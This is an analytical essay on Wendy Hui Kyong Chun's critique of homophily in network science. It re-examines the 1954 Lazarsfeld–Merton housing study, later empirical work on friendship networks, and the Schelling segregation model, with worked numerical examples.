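# Wendy Hui Kyong Chun on homophily and segregation in networks

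## What homophily means and what Chun objects to

Homophily is the tendency of people to have ties with others who resemble them. Friends, spouses and workmates share a race, an age group, a religion or a level of schooling more often than they would if ties formed at random. Two American sociologists, Paul Lazarsfeld and Robert Merton, introduced the word in print in 1954, in an essay on friendship in two housing projects. It is now a basic term in network science, which studies subjects such as friendships, markets and epidemics as patterns of connection.

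Wendy Hui Kyong Chun, a media theorist, is a sharp critic of the term. She trained in systems design engineering as well as in literature and media theory, and chaired the department of modern culture and media at Brown University. In 2018 she moved to Simon Fraser University in Canada, where she became founding director of the Digital Democracies Institute. Lazarsfeld and Merton studied homophily to find out when similar people become friends and when they do not. Chun argues that network scientists now take it for granted that they do. In *Uncovering the Humanities in Data Science*, a podcast from the Cogut Institute for the Humanities, she said that within social media networks the idea is "considered to be absolutely true".

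Chun came to the subject through recommendation systems, the software that predicts what or whom a user will like. In The New Inquiry's *Reimagining Networks*, an interview, she recalls reading the field's main papers and textbooks and finding that homophily, the idea that similarity breeds connection, was central to them, with racial segregation as a stock example. She objects that this idea leaves out other kinds of connection and, more seriously, that it "naturalizes racism and obscures institutional and economic factors". If segregation comes from people's preference for others like themselves, nobody needs to ask about mortgage lenders, housing authorities or the white households that left when black ones arrived. Chun can accept that American friendships divide by race and still object to the explanation that the word "homophily" implies.

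Chun has made the case in four main texts. Her chapter "Queerying Homophily", in *Pattern Discrimination* (Apprich, Chun and colleagues, 2018), criticizes network science and its textbooks. "Homophily: The Urban History of an Algorithm" (Kurgan, Brawley and colleagues, 2019), which she wrote with Laura Kurgan, Dare Brawley, Brian House and Jia Zhang, uses Merton's archive to trace where the concept came from. *Living In/difference, or How to Imagine Ambi-valent Networks* (Albrecht, Chun and Kurgan, 2021) reworks the surviving housing data and proposes "in/difference", a term for living alongside people who differ without having to be their friend or enemy. The fourth text is "Homophily, or the Swarming of the Segregated Neighborhood", the second chapter of her book *Discriminating Data* (Chun, 2021).

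### Counting similar friends

A network consists of nodes and ties. A node can be a person, a firm or a web page, and a tie is whatever relation the researcher records, such as friendship, marriage or an exchange of emails. Homophily always concerns a particular trait. In the 1954 definition, which Kurgan and colleagues quote, it is a tendency for friendships to form between people "alike in some designated respect", and heterophily is the tendency for friendships to form between people who differ in that respect. One tie can therefore be both, as when a husband and wife share an age, religion and level of schooling but differ in sex. This is why Chun remarks in "Queerying Homophily" that a field that treats homophily as the rule makes heterosexuality an anomaly.

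Lazarsfeld and Merton also distinguished status homophily, which is similarity in social characteristics such as race, sex, age, education or occupation, from value homophily, which is similarity in attitudes and beliefs. The distinction matters for working out causes because friends may come to share a belief by persuading each other, while their being the same age can't be a result of the friendship.

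Two more terms come from *Birds of a Feather* (McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook, 2001), the standard review of the research. Baseline homophily is the similarity that chance alone would produce, given who is available to meet. Inbreeding homophily is similarity beyond that baseline. Both names are a little misleading, because a result of chance is hardly a tendency and "inbreeding" here has nothing to do with kinship.

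Suppose a school has 1,000 students, 800 in group X and 200 in group Y. If students made friends at random, about 80% of an X student's friends would be in X, and about 20% of a Y student's friends would be in Y. X students therefore show inbreeding homophily only if more than 80% of their friends are in X.

Suppose a survey then finds that X students' friends are 90% X. Because friendship is mutual here, this figure determines the share of Y students' friends who are Y. The X students have 8,000 friendships, of which 800 are with Y students. Those 800 are also among the Y students' 2,000 friendships, which leaves 1,200, or 60%, within group Y. X students are therefore 10 points above their baseline, and Y students are 40 points above theirs. Both surpluses reflect the same shortfall, since chance would have produced 1,600 friendships between the groups and only half of them exist. The larger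 surplus for Y therefore doesn't mean that the minority keeps to itself four times as much. Dividing each surplus by its largest possible value, 20 points for X and 80 for Y, gives one half for both groups. The count doesn't show whether anyone declined the missing friendships, or who did.

Several different histories would produce these numbers. Students in both groups may prefer friends from their own group. Or X students may reject Y students who wanted to be friends; a tie requires both people, so one group's preference can exclude the other. Or the timetable may produce the pattern without anyone preferring or rejecting anyone. Suppose all 200 Y students are in classes that are 60% Y, about 133 X students fill the other seats, the remaining X students have classes of their own, and everyone makes friends at random among their classmates. The survey will again find 60% and 90%. Segregated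 housing can have the same effect because students walk home with their neighbors, and segregated workplaces can have it on adults.

McPherson and colleagues were aware of this. They warn in a footnote that inbreeding homophily, as they use the term, "does not in any sense indicate choice or agency purified of structural factors". It includes the effects of personal preference, of organizations, and of other traits correlated with the one under study.

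Once friendships are lopsided, triadic closure, the tendency of two people who share a friend to become friends themselves, helps keep them that way. In the example school, six of a typical Y student's ten friends are Y, and their friends are 60% Y; the other four are X, and their friends are 10% Y. Her friends of friends are therefore about 40% Y, twice the share in the school. If she picks new friends at random from that group, the surplus of Y students over their share in the school will be 20 percentage points, half the 40-point surplus among her current friends, even if she has no preference for Y students. On these simple assumptions, the divide would fade under closure alone, so something else, such as a preference for similar friends or a shared timetable, must keep renewing it.

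### Preference and opportunity

To separate people's preferences from their opportunities to meet, researchers need records of who could have met whom, and when. Kossinets and Watts (2009) used such records from a large American university in *Origins of Homophily in an Evolving Social Network*. They distinguished choice homophily, which comes from individuals' preference for similar people, from induced homophily, which comes from the similarity of people within the classes, workplaces and circles of friends where they meet. Induced homophily is the amount that random mixing within those groups would produce, given who belongs to which, and choice homophily is the excess over that amount.

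This pair of terms draws a different distinction from baseline and inbreeding. In the version of the school example where the timetable caused the 40-point surplus, the whole surplus is inbreeding homophily, because it exceeds what the make-up of the school would produce. It is also entirely induced, because it disappears when the comparison is with classmates rather than the whole school.

The study covered 30,396 students, faculty and staff and about 7.2 million emails over 270 days. The researchers could not read the messages. They counted a tie between two people when each had written to the other within the past 60 days, and they updated the network every day to detect new ties. They scored each pair's similarity from 0 to 6, with one point for each match on gender, age, status at the university, academic field, year, and whether they came from the United States. They used course registers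 to identify students who took classes together. They counted two people as sharing another group or activity if both had received at least 140 of the same mass emails in a semester.

Across all pairs, each additional shared trait multiplied the odds of a new tie by 1.89, so a pair alike in all six traits was about 50 times as likely to connect as a pair alike in none. Much of this apparent preference arose because similar people were already connected through mutual contacts or shared groups. The multiplier fell to 1.26 among people who already had a contact in common, and to 1.03, almost no effect, among people who shared a group. It was highest, at 2.02, between people far apart in the network, who hardly ever formed ties. Roughly 60% of new ties arose between friends of friends and 30% between people who shared a group, with some overlap.

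Kossinets and Watts also checked whether preference could have acted earlier, when people chose their groups. For two people with no common group in the fall, each shared trait multiplied the odds that they would have one in the spring by 2.60. Similarity still mattered for pairs who had already shared a group (1.26). It is unclear whether these results reflect preference, because universities are largely organized by status, field and year. Two second-year chemistry students will end up in the same laboratory class whether or not they like being around other chemists.

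The two researchers concluded that choice and opportunity both matter and reinforce each other. They also suggested that even a weak preference could grow into a striking pattern over many rounds, as similar people join the same circles and meet more similar people there. They were open that this second idea was speculation, and they did not run a simulation to test it.

The study partly supports Chun's argument. It backs her suspicion of explanations that go straight from similarity to liking, since it found a strong pattern where liking explained little of the immediate choice. But it offers no evidence that discrimination explains the rest. The records had no data on race or economic status, and the researchers acknowledged that preferences on such traits might be stronger. Their definition of a tie also hides rebuffs, because it treats an unanswered message the same as no message. The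 study also somewhat weakens the claim that network scientists stopped asking where homophily comes from, since Duncan Watts, whom Chun herself describes as a pioneer of the field, was asking that in 2009.

### Four uses of one word

Much of the dispute depends on what "homophily" means in a given sentence, and there are at least four candidates.

"Homophily" can name an observed pattern, for example that 60% of the Y students' friends are Y. We can check this by counting. Lazarsfeld and Merton used the word in this sense, calling homophily and heterophily "descriptive, not interpretative, concepts" in a footnote that Albrecht and colleagues quote.

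Homophily can also mean a preference that explains the pattern. In this sense, the Y students have mostly Y friends because they like being among Y students. This is a causal claim, so it needs evidence of the kind that Kossinets and Watts collected, or better. It is easy to mistake the pattern for the preference because the 1954 definition uses the word "tendency", which can describe either.

In a model, homophily is an assumption. A researcher might simulate students who drop any friend who differs from them too much, to see what follows. The economist Thomas Schelling gave simulated households a similar rule in his 1971 model of residential segregation. Such an assumption can be useful without being true of anyone, but it becomes a problem if readers take a result that depends on it as an account of how real schools or cities came to be divided.

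Finally, homophily can be a rule for designing a system. The school might give every newcomer a list of people to meet, with members of the newcomer's own group at the top. Such a rule can't be true or false, but it has effects, and whoever wrote it can change it. Kurgan and colleagues believe homophily has become "a rule for algorithms".

Moving from one of these uses to another requires an argument, and Chun charges that network scientists often move without one. In "Queerying Homophily" she calls homophily a commonsense concept that "slips between effect and cause". Readers can check this charge against particular papers, models and platforms. Her own wording is not always careful on the same point. In the same sentence, she writes that homophily "assumes and creates segregation". A pattern in a survey cannot assume anything, and a preference creates segregation only where people have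 the means to act on it. The phrase makes sense for a model, which may include segregation as an assumption, and for a design rule, which may create it. To support the claim, Chun has to show that network scientists' models contain the assumption and that platforms follow the rule.

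## The 1954 housing study and what Chun finds in it

The study that introduced "homophily" in print came out of a larger project on American public housing, which Merton directed at Columbia University in the 1940s. The country was short of homes, and politicians disagreed about whether governments or private builders should supply them. Merton's researchers wanted to know how tenants felt about living in planned communities, and they treated friendships between tenants as a sign that a community was working. Patricia Salter West and Marie Jahoda led the fieldwork and drafted a book-length report with Merton, "Patterns of Social Life", which was never published. Lazarsfeld and Merton instead published a chapter, "Friendship as Social Process", in the collection *Freedom and Control in Modern Society* (1954).

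Chun and her coauthors examined the surviving archival drafts, code books and tables. They argue that the unpublished report treated homophily more cautiously than the chapter did, and that later network scientists ignored even the cautions that Lazarsfeld and Merton published.

### Craftown and Hilltown

The researchers studied two housing projects under code names. Craftown was Winfield, New Jersey, a cooperative dating from the Second World War that housed some 700 white families. Hilltown was Addison Terrace in Pittsburgh, a public project that opened in 1940 and housed about 800 families. About 51% of its residents were black. According to Albrecht and colleagues, the researchers added Addison Terrace nine months after Winfield, almost solely because of its racial makeup.

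Addison Terrace housed both Black and white tenants, but in separate buildings, in what the researchers called a "checkerboard" plan, except for one building where they lived on separate floors. Tenants had to leave once their income passed a limit. White tenants tended to move on quickly, while Black tenants stayed because employers discriminated against them and they could rarely get the federally insured mortgages that helped white families buy homes.

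Interviewers spent about four hours with one member of almost every household and asked more than 100 questions, including who the resident's three closest friends were, wherever they lived. In both projects, nearly all of these friends were of the resident's own race and sex. The racial result means little in Craftown, where residents had no black neighbors to name, but it is striking in Hilltown, where random mixing would have made about half of the friendships interracial.

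The layout of the buildings probably explains a good part of this. Albrecht and colleagues found that women made most of their local friends in or near their own building. They usually met as neighbors, and the laundry was the next most common meeting place. Women accounted for 60% of the respondents and 75% of the friendships the researchers analyzed, and 63% of all respondents had children under 18. A mother who had to stay within sight of her children would have met mostly people from her own building, where everyone was of her race. Kossinets and Watts call this kind of homophily "induced."

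The buildings are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Some laundries served both races, so women had chances to meet. The researchers also reported "embarrassment in many meetings to get races together", which Albrecht and colleagues attribute to the white residents. Nobody has separated the effect of the buildings from the effect of prejudice, and the surviving records may not be enough to do so.

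Lazarsfeld and Merton warned readers in a footnote not to make too much of the racial divide, which was so extreme only among the closest friends. Among people who were less close, they wrote, there were "numerous personal relations across race lines in Hilltown", which the full report would describe. Chun and Solomun (2023) quote this footnote in *Polarization as the Technological Goal*. In *Discriminating Data*, Chun asks what Lazarsfeld and Merton would have found if they had analyzed friends and acquaintances instead of three closest friends. Judging by the footnote, they would have found a weaker divide, though we can't know how much weaker.

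### Sorting residents by their views on race

The chapter is best known for its claim about values. Lazarsfeld and Merton used two of the interview questions to measure residents' racial attitudes: whether black and white people should live together in housing projects, and whether they got along in Hilltown. "Liberals" answered yes to both and "illiberals" answered no to both. "Ambivalents" thought the races should not share a project but admitted they got along in Hilltown. The scheme has no name for someone who favored mixed housing but thought the races did not get along there.

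Kurgan and colleagues report that 34% of white residents were liberal, 45% ambivalent and 21% illiberal, while 88% of black residents were liberal. Their later archival work corrects Chun's statement in "Queerying Homophily" that the researchers classified all of the black residents as liberal.

Lazarsfeld and Merton then left the black residents out of the analysis and asked whether white residents chose friends who shared their views. They measured this by over-selection, which compares the number of friendships of some kind with the number that chance would produce:

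over-selection = (observed − expected) ÷ expected

If a third of the possible friends are liberal, for example, a group of residents with 60 friendships would have 20 liberal friends by chance. If the group has 30, it over-selects liberals by 50%. If it has fewer than 20, it under-selects them. Lazarsfeld and Merton reported that liberals over-selected liberals by 43% and under-selected illiberals by 53%. Illiberals over-selected illiberals by 30% and under-selected liberals by 39%. Ambivalents neither over-selected nor under-selected.

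The chapter gave these percentages without the numbers of friendships behind them, some of which Albrecht and colleagues found. Illiberals had 12 friendships with other illiberals, where chance would have produced about 9, so the published 30% is a surplus of about three friendships. (Three is 33% of 9, but an expected value of 9.2, rounded down to 9, would explain the 30%.) If chance produces nine such friendships on average, it will produce twelve or more about one time in five, so the surplus is weak evidence that illiberals sought each other out.

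Merton, West and Jahoda knew this, and noted in the unpublished report that there were fewer than 15 friendships in each of three categories: liberals with illiberals, illiberals with liberals, and illiberals with illiberals. They called this "too slight a basis for reliable estimates". Three of the four published percentages come from those categories. The exception is the liberals' 43% over-selection of one another.

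The numbers in the 2019 essay by Kurgan and colleagues also present a problem. They report that liberals' friends were 45% liberal, 34% ambivalent and 20% illiberal, and that illiberals' friends were 20% liberal, 56% ambivalent and 24% illiberal. With the published over-selection figures, one should be able to calculate from these percentages the share that Lazarsfeld and Merton expected by chance.

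| Friendships | Share in the 2019 essay | Published over- or under-selection | Chance share this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals with liberals | 45% | +43% | 31% |
| Illiberals with liberals | 20% | −39% | 33% |
| Illiberals with illiberals | 24% | +30% | 18% |
| Liberals with illiberals | 20% | −53% | 43% |

The first three rows are roughly consistent with a white population that was 34% liberal and 21% illiberal, but the last row is not. Chance is very unlikely to have given liberals 43% illiberal friends when only 21% of white residents were illiberal. If the published 53% is right, about 9 or 10% of the liberals' friends were illiberal, not 20%. The essay's figures for liberals (45, 34 and 20) are also suspiciously close to the shares of ambivalents, liberals and illiberals among white residents (45, 34 and 21), so a copying error is possible. Resolving the discrepancy would require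 the original friendship table.

The illiberals' figures are consistent with each other, and they allow one more check. If 12 friendships were 24% of the total, illiberals had about 50 friendships, of which about 10 were with liberals. Chance would have produced about 16. If each friendship were an independent draw, a shortfall that large would occur only about three times in a hundred. The friendships weren't quite independent, since one resident could name several friends, so the true probability is higher. Still, the evidence that illiberals and liberals avoided each other seems stronger than the evidence that illiberals preferred each other. Albrecht and colleagues concentrate on the three surplus friendships, which are the weakest of the published results.

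### The missing half of Hilltown

Lazarsfeld and Merton explained in a footnote that they left out black residents because too few of them were illiberal or ambivalent and had friends in Hilltown. This was a real difficulty, because when 88% of a group is liberal, a liberal who chose friends within it at random would choose liberals 88% of the time. Even a liberal whose friends were all liberal would over-select liberals by only 14%.

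But they did not apply the same standard to white residents. Albrecht and colleagues report that black liberals had 28 friendships with ambivalents, and black ambivalents had 22 with liberals. Both numbers are larger than any of the three white counts that the unpublished report called too small, so if 22 friendships were too few to analyze, 12 were as well.

The omission also changed what the study could find. Black liberals made up about 45% of Hilltown's residents (88% of 51%) and white liberals about 17%. Nearly three-quarters of the residents with liberal views on mixed housing were therefore black, but white liberals almost never named them as close friends. Albrecht and colleagues found no table in the archive that grouped black and white residents together by opinion. Such a table might have shown that agreement about integration did very little to produce friendships between black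 and white residents.

Chun and her coauthors say that Lazarsfeld and Merton's chapter used shared values to explain why friends had the same status, including the same race. If so, the explanation fails in Hilltown, because so many people there agreed across racial lines without becoming close friends. But Lazarsfeld and Merton may not have meant to go that far. Kurgan and colleagues quote a passage in which Lazarsfeld and Merton look forward to a model that would combine the processes behind status homophily and value homophily, which suggests they thought the connection still needed to be worked out.

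The researchers also excluded spouses and, in practice, friends who lived elsewhere. About 75% of respondents were married, and Albrecht and colleagues point out that friendship looks almost completely divided by sex only because husbands and wives did not count as friends. That is a fair point about the result, but it's less persuasive as a criticism of the study, because the researchers wanted to know whether tenants made friends in the project, and most couples presumably arrived already married. Counting spouses would also have barely changed the racial divide, since interracial marriages were rare in the 1940s.

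The loss of outside friends is more serious. Residents named 1,068 close friends who lived outside Addison Terrace and 867 who lived in it. The researchers did not interview the outsiders, so they could not compare their opinions with those of the residents who named them. Most of the friendship tables cover only about 650 friendships, a third of those residents reported. The chapter's findings about values therefore concern a minority of the residents' close friendships, and friends who live elsewhere may differ from those made at Addison Terrace.

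### Ambivalence and in/difference

Lazarsfeld wrote the second half of the chapter, where he tried to explain how friendships form and dissolve. Interviewers had surveyed the residents only once, so he had to imagine what came before and after. He supposed that two people who agree about race find each other's company doubly rewarding, because each can express strong feelings and hear the other endorse them. A liberal and an illiberal would find the subject unpleasant to discuss. If they were friends, they had probably become so before it came up, and the friendship was unlikely to last. The chapter describes this as "leaving demonstrated fact for acknowledged conjecture".

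Ambivalents did not fit well into this scheme. According to Albrecht and colleagues, Lazarsfeld assumed that they would have to become either liberal or illiberal to be comfortable with their friends. Yet they were the largest group of white residents, and no one had observed them changing their minds. The published figures showed no particular pattern in their friendships. Albrecht and colleagues conclude that Lazarsfeld treated an ordinary and possibly stable attitude as temporary because his model could not accommodate it.

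The unpublished report gave ambivalents more attention. Merton, West and Jahoda noted that white liberals had more friendships with ambivalents than illiberals did, simply because there were more liberals. They also described homophily as "not a fixed tendency". In a passage that Kurgan and colleagues quote, they attributed it to "special circumstances which foster parochialism and curb a sense of community". On this account, homophily arises in a neighborhood under certain conditions, and a different housing policy might prevent it. This is the best support in the archive for Chun's view that the concept of homophily did not have to develop as it did.

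Kurgan and colleagues add that most of the white friendships were between people with different racial attitudes. This is weaker evidence against homophily than it sounds, because with groups of 34%, 45% and 21%, random mixing would put only about 36% of friendships within a single group (0.34² + 0.45² + 0.21²). Most friendships could therefore be mixed even with a fair amount of homophily.

"In/difference" develops this interest in the ambivalents. Albrecht and colleagues looked at survey questions that the 1954 chapter had not used and found few signs of serious conflict over race. Sixty percent of respondents said black and white residents were getting along about the same as when they moved in, and 30% said better. When asked how living alongside the other race compared with what they had expected, 77% gave answers that the coauthors count as indifferent: they had got used to it, found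 it tolerable, could not say or had never thought about it.

The coauthors infer that people with no strong feelings about their neighbors kept the peace in Addison Terrace. The slash in "in/difference" joins this indifference to living in difference, among people unlike oneself. They argue that the researchers' count of close friends was the wrong test of a community, since friendship is "hardly a necessary condition for co-existence". People can live for years next to a neighbor who is nosy and noisy. A network of friendships doesn't record this, so two neighbors who put up with each other every day look the same in it as two people who have never met.

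The idea is appealing and identifies a real limitation of friendship data, but the evidence from Addison Terrace is much less reassuring than the coauthors' conclusion. By definition, the white ambivalents thought that black and white people should not live in the same project, and together with the illiberals they made up 66% of white residents. At the same time, 280 of the 357 white residents, or 78%, said that the races got along pretty well. Many white tenants apparently lived peacefully beside black neighbors they would have preferred to house elsewhere. This kind of coexistence would offer black tenants little protection if the white majority got its way.

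The survey answers are also hard to interpret. Someone who thought relations were bad from the start could say that they were "about the same", and someone who called them "tolerable" could still feel a good deal of resentment. Albrecht and colleagues ask whether black residents felt free to tell the researchers what they thought. The separate buildings may have helped to produce the indifference, since it's easier to have no opinion of people who live in a different building. In/difference therefore seems more convincing as a proposal about what networks could record than as a finding about how Hilltown worked.

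The coauthors' pictures of the network don't settle the matter either, because the cards that recorded who was friends with whom are lost. The coauthors say in a note that they assigned the friendships at random. In one version they drew only the friendships inside the project, and the network breaks up into small clusters and isolated residents. When they added outside friends and spouses, the gaps filled in. In another set of pictures they colored the residents who had given ambivalent or indifferent answers, and these residents appear throughout the network.

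The pictures can illustrate how much a network changes when a researcher counts more kinds of ties, but not where the ambivalent residents were in the real network. The random assignment would have scattered them the same way whether they had been friends only with each other or had linked every liberal to an illiberal.

### Does the origin matter?

Even if the Hilltown study were worthless, homophily could still be common. McPherson and colleagues cite work from 1929, long before the Hilltown study, which noted that schoolchildren were more likely to befriend and play with children who resembled them. Later studies, including the one Kossinets and Watts based on emails, do not use the Hilltown data. Anyone who wants to show that friends are no more alike than chance would make them has to address this other evidence, which does not depend on the three surplus friendships in Pittsburgh.

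Chun can reply that she is not trying to show this. Her complaint is that the caveats were dropped. As she tells Solomun, a "highly qualified discussion" of homophily became the justification for treating it as natural. She also doesn't portray Merton as a defender of segregation. He signed the social scientists' statement supporting desegregation in *Brown v. Board of Education*, the Supreme Court case on segregated schools. In 1951 the housing advocate Catherine Bauer cited the Addison Terrace research when she questioned whether neighborhoods need similar residents to hold together.

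The reply is a good one, but Chun's account doesn't distinguish between cautions that disappeared at different times. The warning about fewer than 15 friendships was in the unpublished report but not in the chapter. Lazarsfeld and Merton are responsible for that omission, and scientists who read only the chapter could not have known about the warning. The 1954 chapter did include other cautions: that homophily is a descriptive concept, that many looser ties crossed racial lines, that the figures on values excluded black residents, and that the account of how friendships develop was conjecture. Anyone who cited the chapter could have read those. To show that network scientists disregarded them, Chun needs evidence from their own reviews, textbooks and models.

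## The argument that homophily became an axiom

Chun takes this evidence mainly from a review article, a textbook and two computer models. The argument she builds on them in "Queerying Homophily" has four steps:

1. Network scientists start from homophily. They assume that similar people connect.
2. From that start, segregation looks like the sum of many personal preferences.
3. Law, money and racism therefore drop out of the explanation.
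4. When scientists build models on homophily, they "discover" the segregation they assumed.

In Chun's words, homophily as a starting point "cooks the ending point it discovers". Some steps in her argument could be true even if others are false. For example, scientists could measure homophily carefully and still neglect racism when they explain it.

### Assumption or finding?

At least one sociologist openly treated homophily as an axiom, a statement assumed without testing. In an endnote, Chun cites Peter Blau's *Inequality and Heterogeneity* (1977), where "Axiom A1.1" is that people associate more within their own groups than across them. But Blau used the axiom in an argument for mixing. He thought that strong bonds within groups sustain bigotry and that a society cannot have too much heterogeneity.

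Chun takes her definition of the axiom, "similarity breeds connection," from McPherson and colleagues, who were summarizing decades of measurements. In one national survey, only 8% of American adults who named at least two confidants named one of another race, and their confidants were less than a seventh as racially mixed as they would have been if chosen at random. In a study of schools, third graders had about two-thirds of the cross-race friendships that chance would produce, and middle schoolers had 10%. Researchers could have found otherwise, so homophily in this sense is a finding. The school figures also make it look less like a constant of human nature, since it grows much stronger between third grade and middle school.

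The wording of "Birds of a Feather" is less careful than its evidence. The abstract opens with a causal claim, "Similarity breeds connection", but the main text defines homophily only as a pattern, a higher rate of contact between similar people. The paper also begins its history of the idea with Aristotle and Plato, which Chun reads as a sign that it treats the idea as timeless. She acknowledges its footnote, which says that both philosophers also thought opposites might attract.

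The textbook is *Networks, Crowds, and Markets* (2010), by the economist David Easley and the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg. In passages that Chun quotes, they call homophily one of the most basic notions governing social networks, but they also describe it as a starting point for deeper questions, including why it exists. A University of Toronto course that uses the book, *Social and Information Networks* (2024), covers one such question, whether people select friends who resemble them or friends influence each other until they are alike. The course describes this question as important and "often controversial", so it doesn't present the cause of homophily as settled. But both answers concern the friends themselves, so neither leads students to ask about landlords or employers.

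Andreas Wimmer and Kevin Lewis (2010) studied the Facebook pages of a college cohort of 1,640 students. Chun reports that they found much of what looks like racial homophily has other sources. These include shared ethnicity, class, home region and cultural taste, as well as people's tendency to return friendships and to befriend their friends' friends.

Homophily by ethnicity can look like homophily by race. Suppose a class of 1,000 includes 50 Chinese and 50 South Asian students, whom the college records as "Asian". Each Chinese student makes three friends among the other Chinese students and seven at random from the whole class. On average, 3.7 of these ten friends will be Asian, compared with one if all ten were chosen at random. A researcher who looks only at race will find strong Asian homophily. But the Chinese students have slightly fewer South Asian friends than they would by chance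 (0.35 instead of 0.5), so a preference for Asians in general can't be the reason.

Chun calls this work important but insufficient. She objects that it still assumes homophily, but at the level of ethnic groups, and that data systems can already target people by such finer combinations of traits. The first objection seems mistaken to the extent that Wimmer and Lewis estimated ethnic homophily from the friendships, because the estimate could have been zero. She has a stronger point if she means that the work leaves the remaining homophily unexplained, since we can know that Chinese students befriend each other without knowing whether other students made them welcome.

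How much homophily researchers find also depends on what they count as a tie. In *Heterophily in rural Malawi* (Weinreb 2014), observers followed 48 adults in one village for nine hours each and logged their 1,811 spoken exchanges with other adults and adolescents, from greetings to long conversations. Almost 64% were between people of opposite sexes. By contrast, when surveys elsewhere in Malawi asked people whom they talked to about family planning, AIDS or religion, 85% to 98% of those named were the same sex as the respondent. Marriage doesn't explain the difference, since opposite-sex exchanges were most likely with unrelated friends and least likely with close family.

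The study is small, it covers sex and kinship but not race, and greeting someone is a weaker tie than confiding in them. But McPherson and colleagues extend the homophily principle even to "mere contact", and contact between the sexes in this village showed the opposite pattern. Surveys that ask for only a few names may systematically exaggerate homophily, a concern also raised about Hilltown, where residents named their three closest friends.

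### Where the explanation stops

Chun writes that in the world of networks "love, not hate, drives segregation". This poorly describes the review by McPherson and colleagues, who devote most of their discussion of causes to where people live, study and work, because these usually prove stronger than personal choice when researchers compare the two. They also report that crimes, including rape, tend to occur between people of the same race. This presumably reflects who is nearby, since similar people liking each other wouldn't explain it, and the same could be true of many friendships.

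More specifically, Chun says that racism, discrimination and history are missing from the review's list of causes. The list consists of geography, family ties, organizations, similar social roles, cognitive processes, and the faster loss of ties between dissimilar people. She is right that discrimination is neither on the list nor in the discussion of any item. Elsewhere in the review, McPherson and colleagues touch on what she says is missing when they recall the research on newly desegregated schools and buses and, in their section on race, mention "personal prejudices". But they attribute these prejudices to differences between groups in education, occupation, income and religion, and they don't ask how far discrimination produced those differences.

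They treat workplaces similarly. They note that about a third of American establishments had an all-white staff, and that the median establishment was 80% white. They use this to explain why coworkers' friendships divide by race, but they don't discuss how employers came to hire such staffs.

Another omission supports Chun more directly. The review reports that African Americans show more inbreeding homophily than whites. Depending on the measure, some of this may be arithmetic, like the minority's larger surplus in the school example. McPherson and colleagues suggest that either the places where minorities meet people may be more segregated or minorities may actively seek out their own group. They don't consider that white people may have turned minorities down. Chun has this in mind when she complains that scientists attribute inequality to the homophily of those who suffer discrimination.

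Her conclusion is therefore stronger than her argument for it. The review largely omits discrimination, but not because it attributes homophily to personal preference. A structural explanation, such as that people befriend their coworkers, can still leave out why those coworkers are white. The sociologists Shepherd and Garip (2020) have since acknowledged a related gap, writing in *The Context of Network Inequality* that "we know very little" about how the settings where relationships form shape people's networks.

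### Schelling's model of segregation

The best-known model in the dispute comes from Schelling's *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971). He imagined two groups whose members move if they dislike the make-up of their immediate neighborhood. Easley and Kleinberg present a version on a grid with some empty squares, where each household has up to eight neighbors.

Suppose every household wants at least three neighbors from its own group. A household in group X has three X neighbors and five O neighbors, so it is content. Then one of the X neighbors leaves. The household now has only two X neighbors, so it moves to an empty square with at least three. Its move adds an X household to an area where X households were already more common, and takes an X neighbor away from the households left behind. Any X household left behind that had exactly three X neighbors will now want to move too. As this continues,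 X households leave the areas where they are scarce and gather where they are plentiful, and O households do the same.

The process can begin with few discontented households. If the groups are equal in size and scattered at random, only about 14% of households with eight neighbors will have fewer than three from their own group. The rest would be happy to stay at first, but some will become discontented as their neighbors leave.

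Chun discusses a simulation from the textbook in which households want four similar neighbors out of eight, and she says, not quite accurately, that each would be happy as a minority. Four of eight is half, and Schelling points out that someone who counts himself is then in a "bare majority" of five out of nine. With a threshold of three, he would be one of four out of nine, a minority. The difference matters because the model is famous for producing segregation from mild preferences. With a threshold of four, every household refuses to be outnumbered, and about 36% are discontented at the random start. American Scientist (2013) reports that households happy with an even mix typically end up with about 80% of their neighbors from their own group. Chun could have made more of this, since the segregation she discusses comes from a stronger demand than she describes.

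Chun objects mainly to what Schelling's model leaves out. The model starts from a random arrangement, whereas American cities started from slavery and legal segregation, followed by redlining, the practice by which lenders and federal agencies denied mortgages in black neighborhoods. Schelling also assumes that anyone dissatisfied can move, but many black tenants at Addison Terrace could not. Chun adds that a rule of moving when outnumbered best describes white flight. If people use it to explain gentrification, families driven out by rising rents will appear to have left by choice. She also argues that the model shows no institution to be at fault because it contains none.

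All of this is true of the model, and Schelling said much of it himself. He wrote that he was leaving out organized discrimination, "legal or illegal", and the separation of rich from poor. He did not claim that these mattered less, and he suggested that his own subject might deserve only "third place". He also warned that one usually can't infer people's motives from the overall pattern. This counts against the view Chun is attacking, because it means a segregated city does not prove that its residents wanted segregation.

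The model isn't simply circular, either. Its result follows from its assumptions, as any mathematical result does, but households that want half their neighbors to be like them end up with 80%, which none of them asked for. Still, the model shouldn't be taken as history. The statistician Cosma Shalizi makes both points in *The Schelling Model* (2012), a page of notes in which he calls the model "extremely beautiful" and says it has "absolutely nothing to do with" the origins of American racial segregation.

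Easley and Kleinberg are less careful than Schelling, at least in the passages that Chun quotes. They describe racially homogeneous neighborhoods in cities as one of the most visible effects of homophily, and then use the model to explain them. This is a claim about real cities, and the model can't support it. They add that other factors make real segregation worse, but the ones they name are also preferences, those of people who want to avoid another group or to live among many members of their own. They don't mention law or lending. This is the best evidence in the essay for Chun's argument, because the explanation here does go from homophily to preference to the segregated city.

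The second model, by Damon Centola and three coauthors (2007), addresses why globalization doesn't make everyone alike. It simulates people who copy cultural traits from their neighbors but may drop a neighbor once they have no traits in common. Distinct cultural groups survived in the simulation. The model would be a nearly circular explanation of how such groups arise, since its rule cuts ties between people who share nothing. It is more informative about whether differences can last.

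Centola and his coauthors also show the carelessness that Chun alleges. In a sentence she quotes, they say that people feel more comfortable in their opinions among others who agree, and that Lazarsfeld and Merton call this "value homophily". They are using Lazarsfeld and Merton's name for a pattern to describe a supposed cause of that pattern.

### The remodeling Chun prefers

Chun recommends *Parable of the Polygons*, an interactive web page by Vi Hart and Nicky Case in which readers move triangles and squares around a board until the shapes are satisfied. She writes that the page takes the desire for desegregation as its default, but it begins with a rule like Schelling's. *These are good shapes, nice shapes* (2022), a post on the website MetaFilter, quotes the rule: a shape wants to move "if less than 1/3 of my neighbors are like me".

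The lessons Chun quotes from the page, including "The past haunts the present" and "Demand diversity near you", introduce the desire for desegregation. On a board that is already segregated, a shape surrounded by its own kind has no reason to move, even if it no longer requires similar neighbors, so the board stays segregated. For the board to mix, shapes must prefer to have some neighbors that differ from them.

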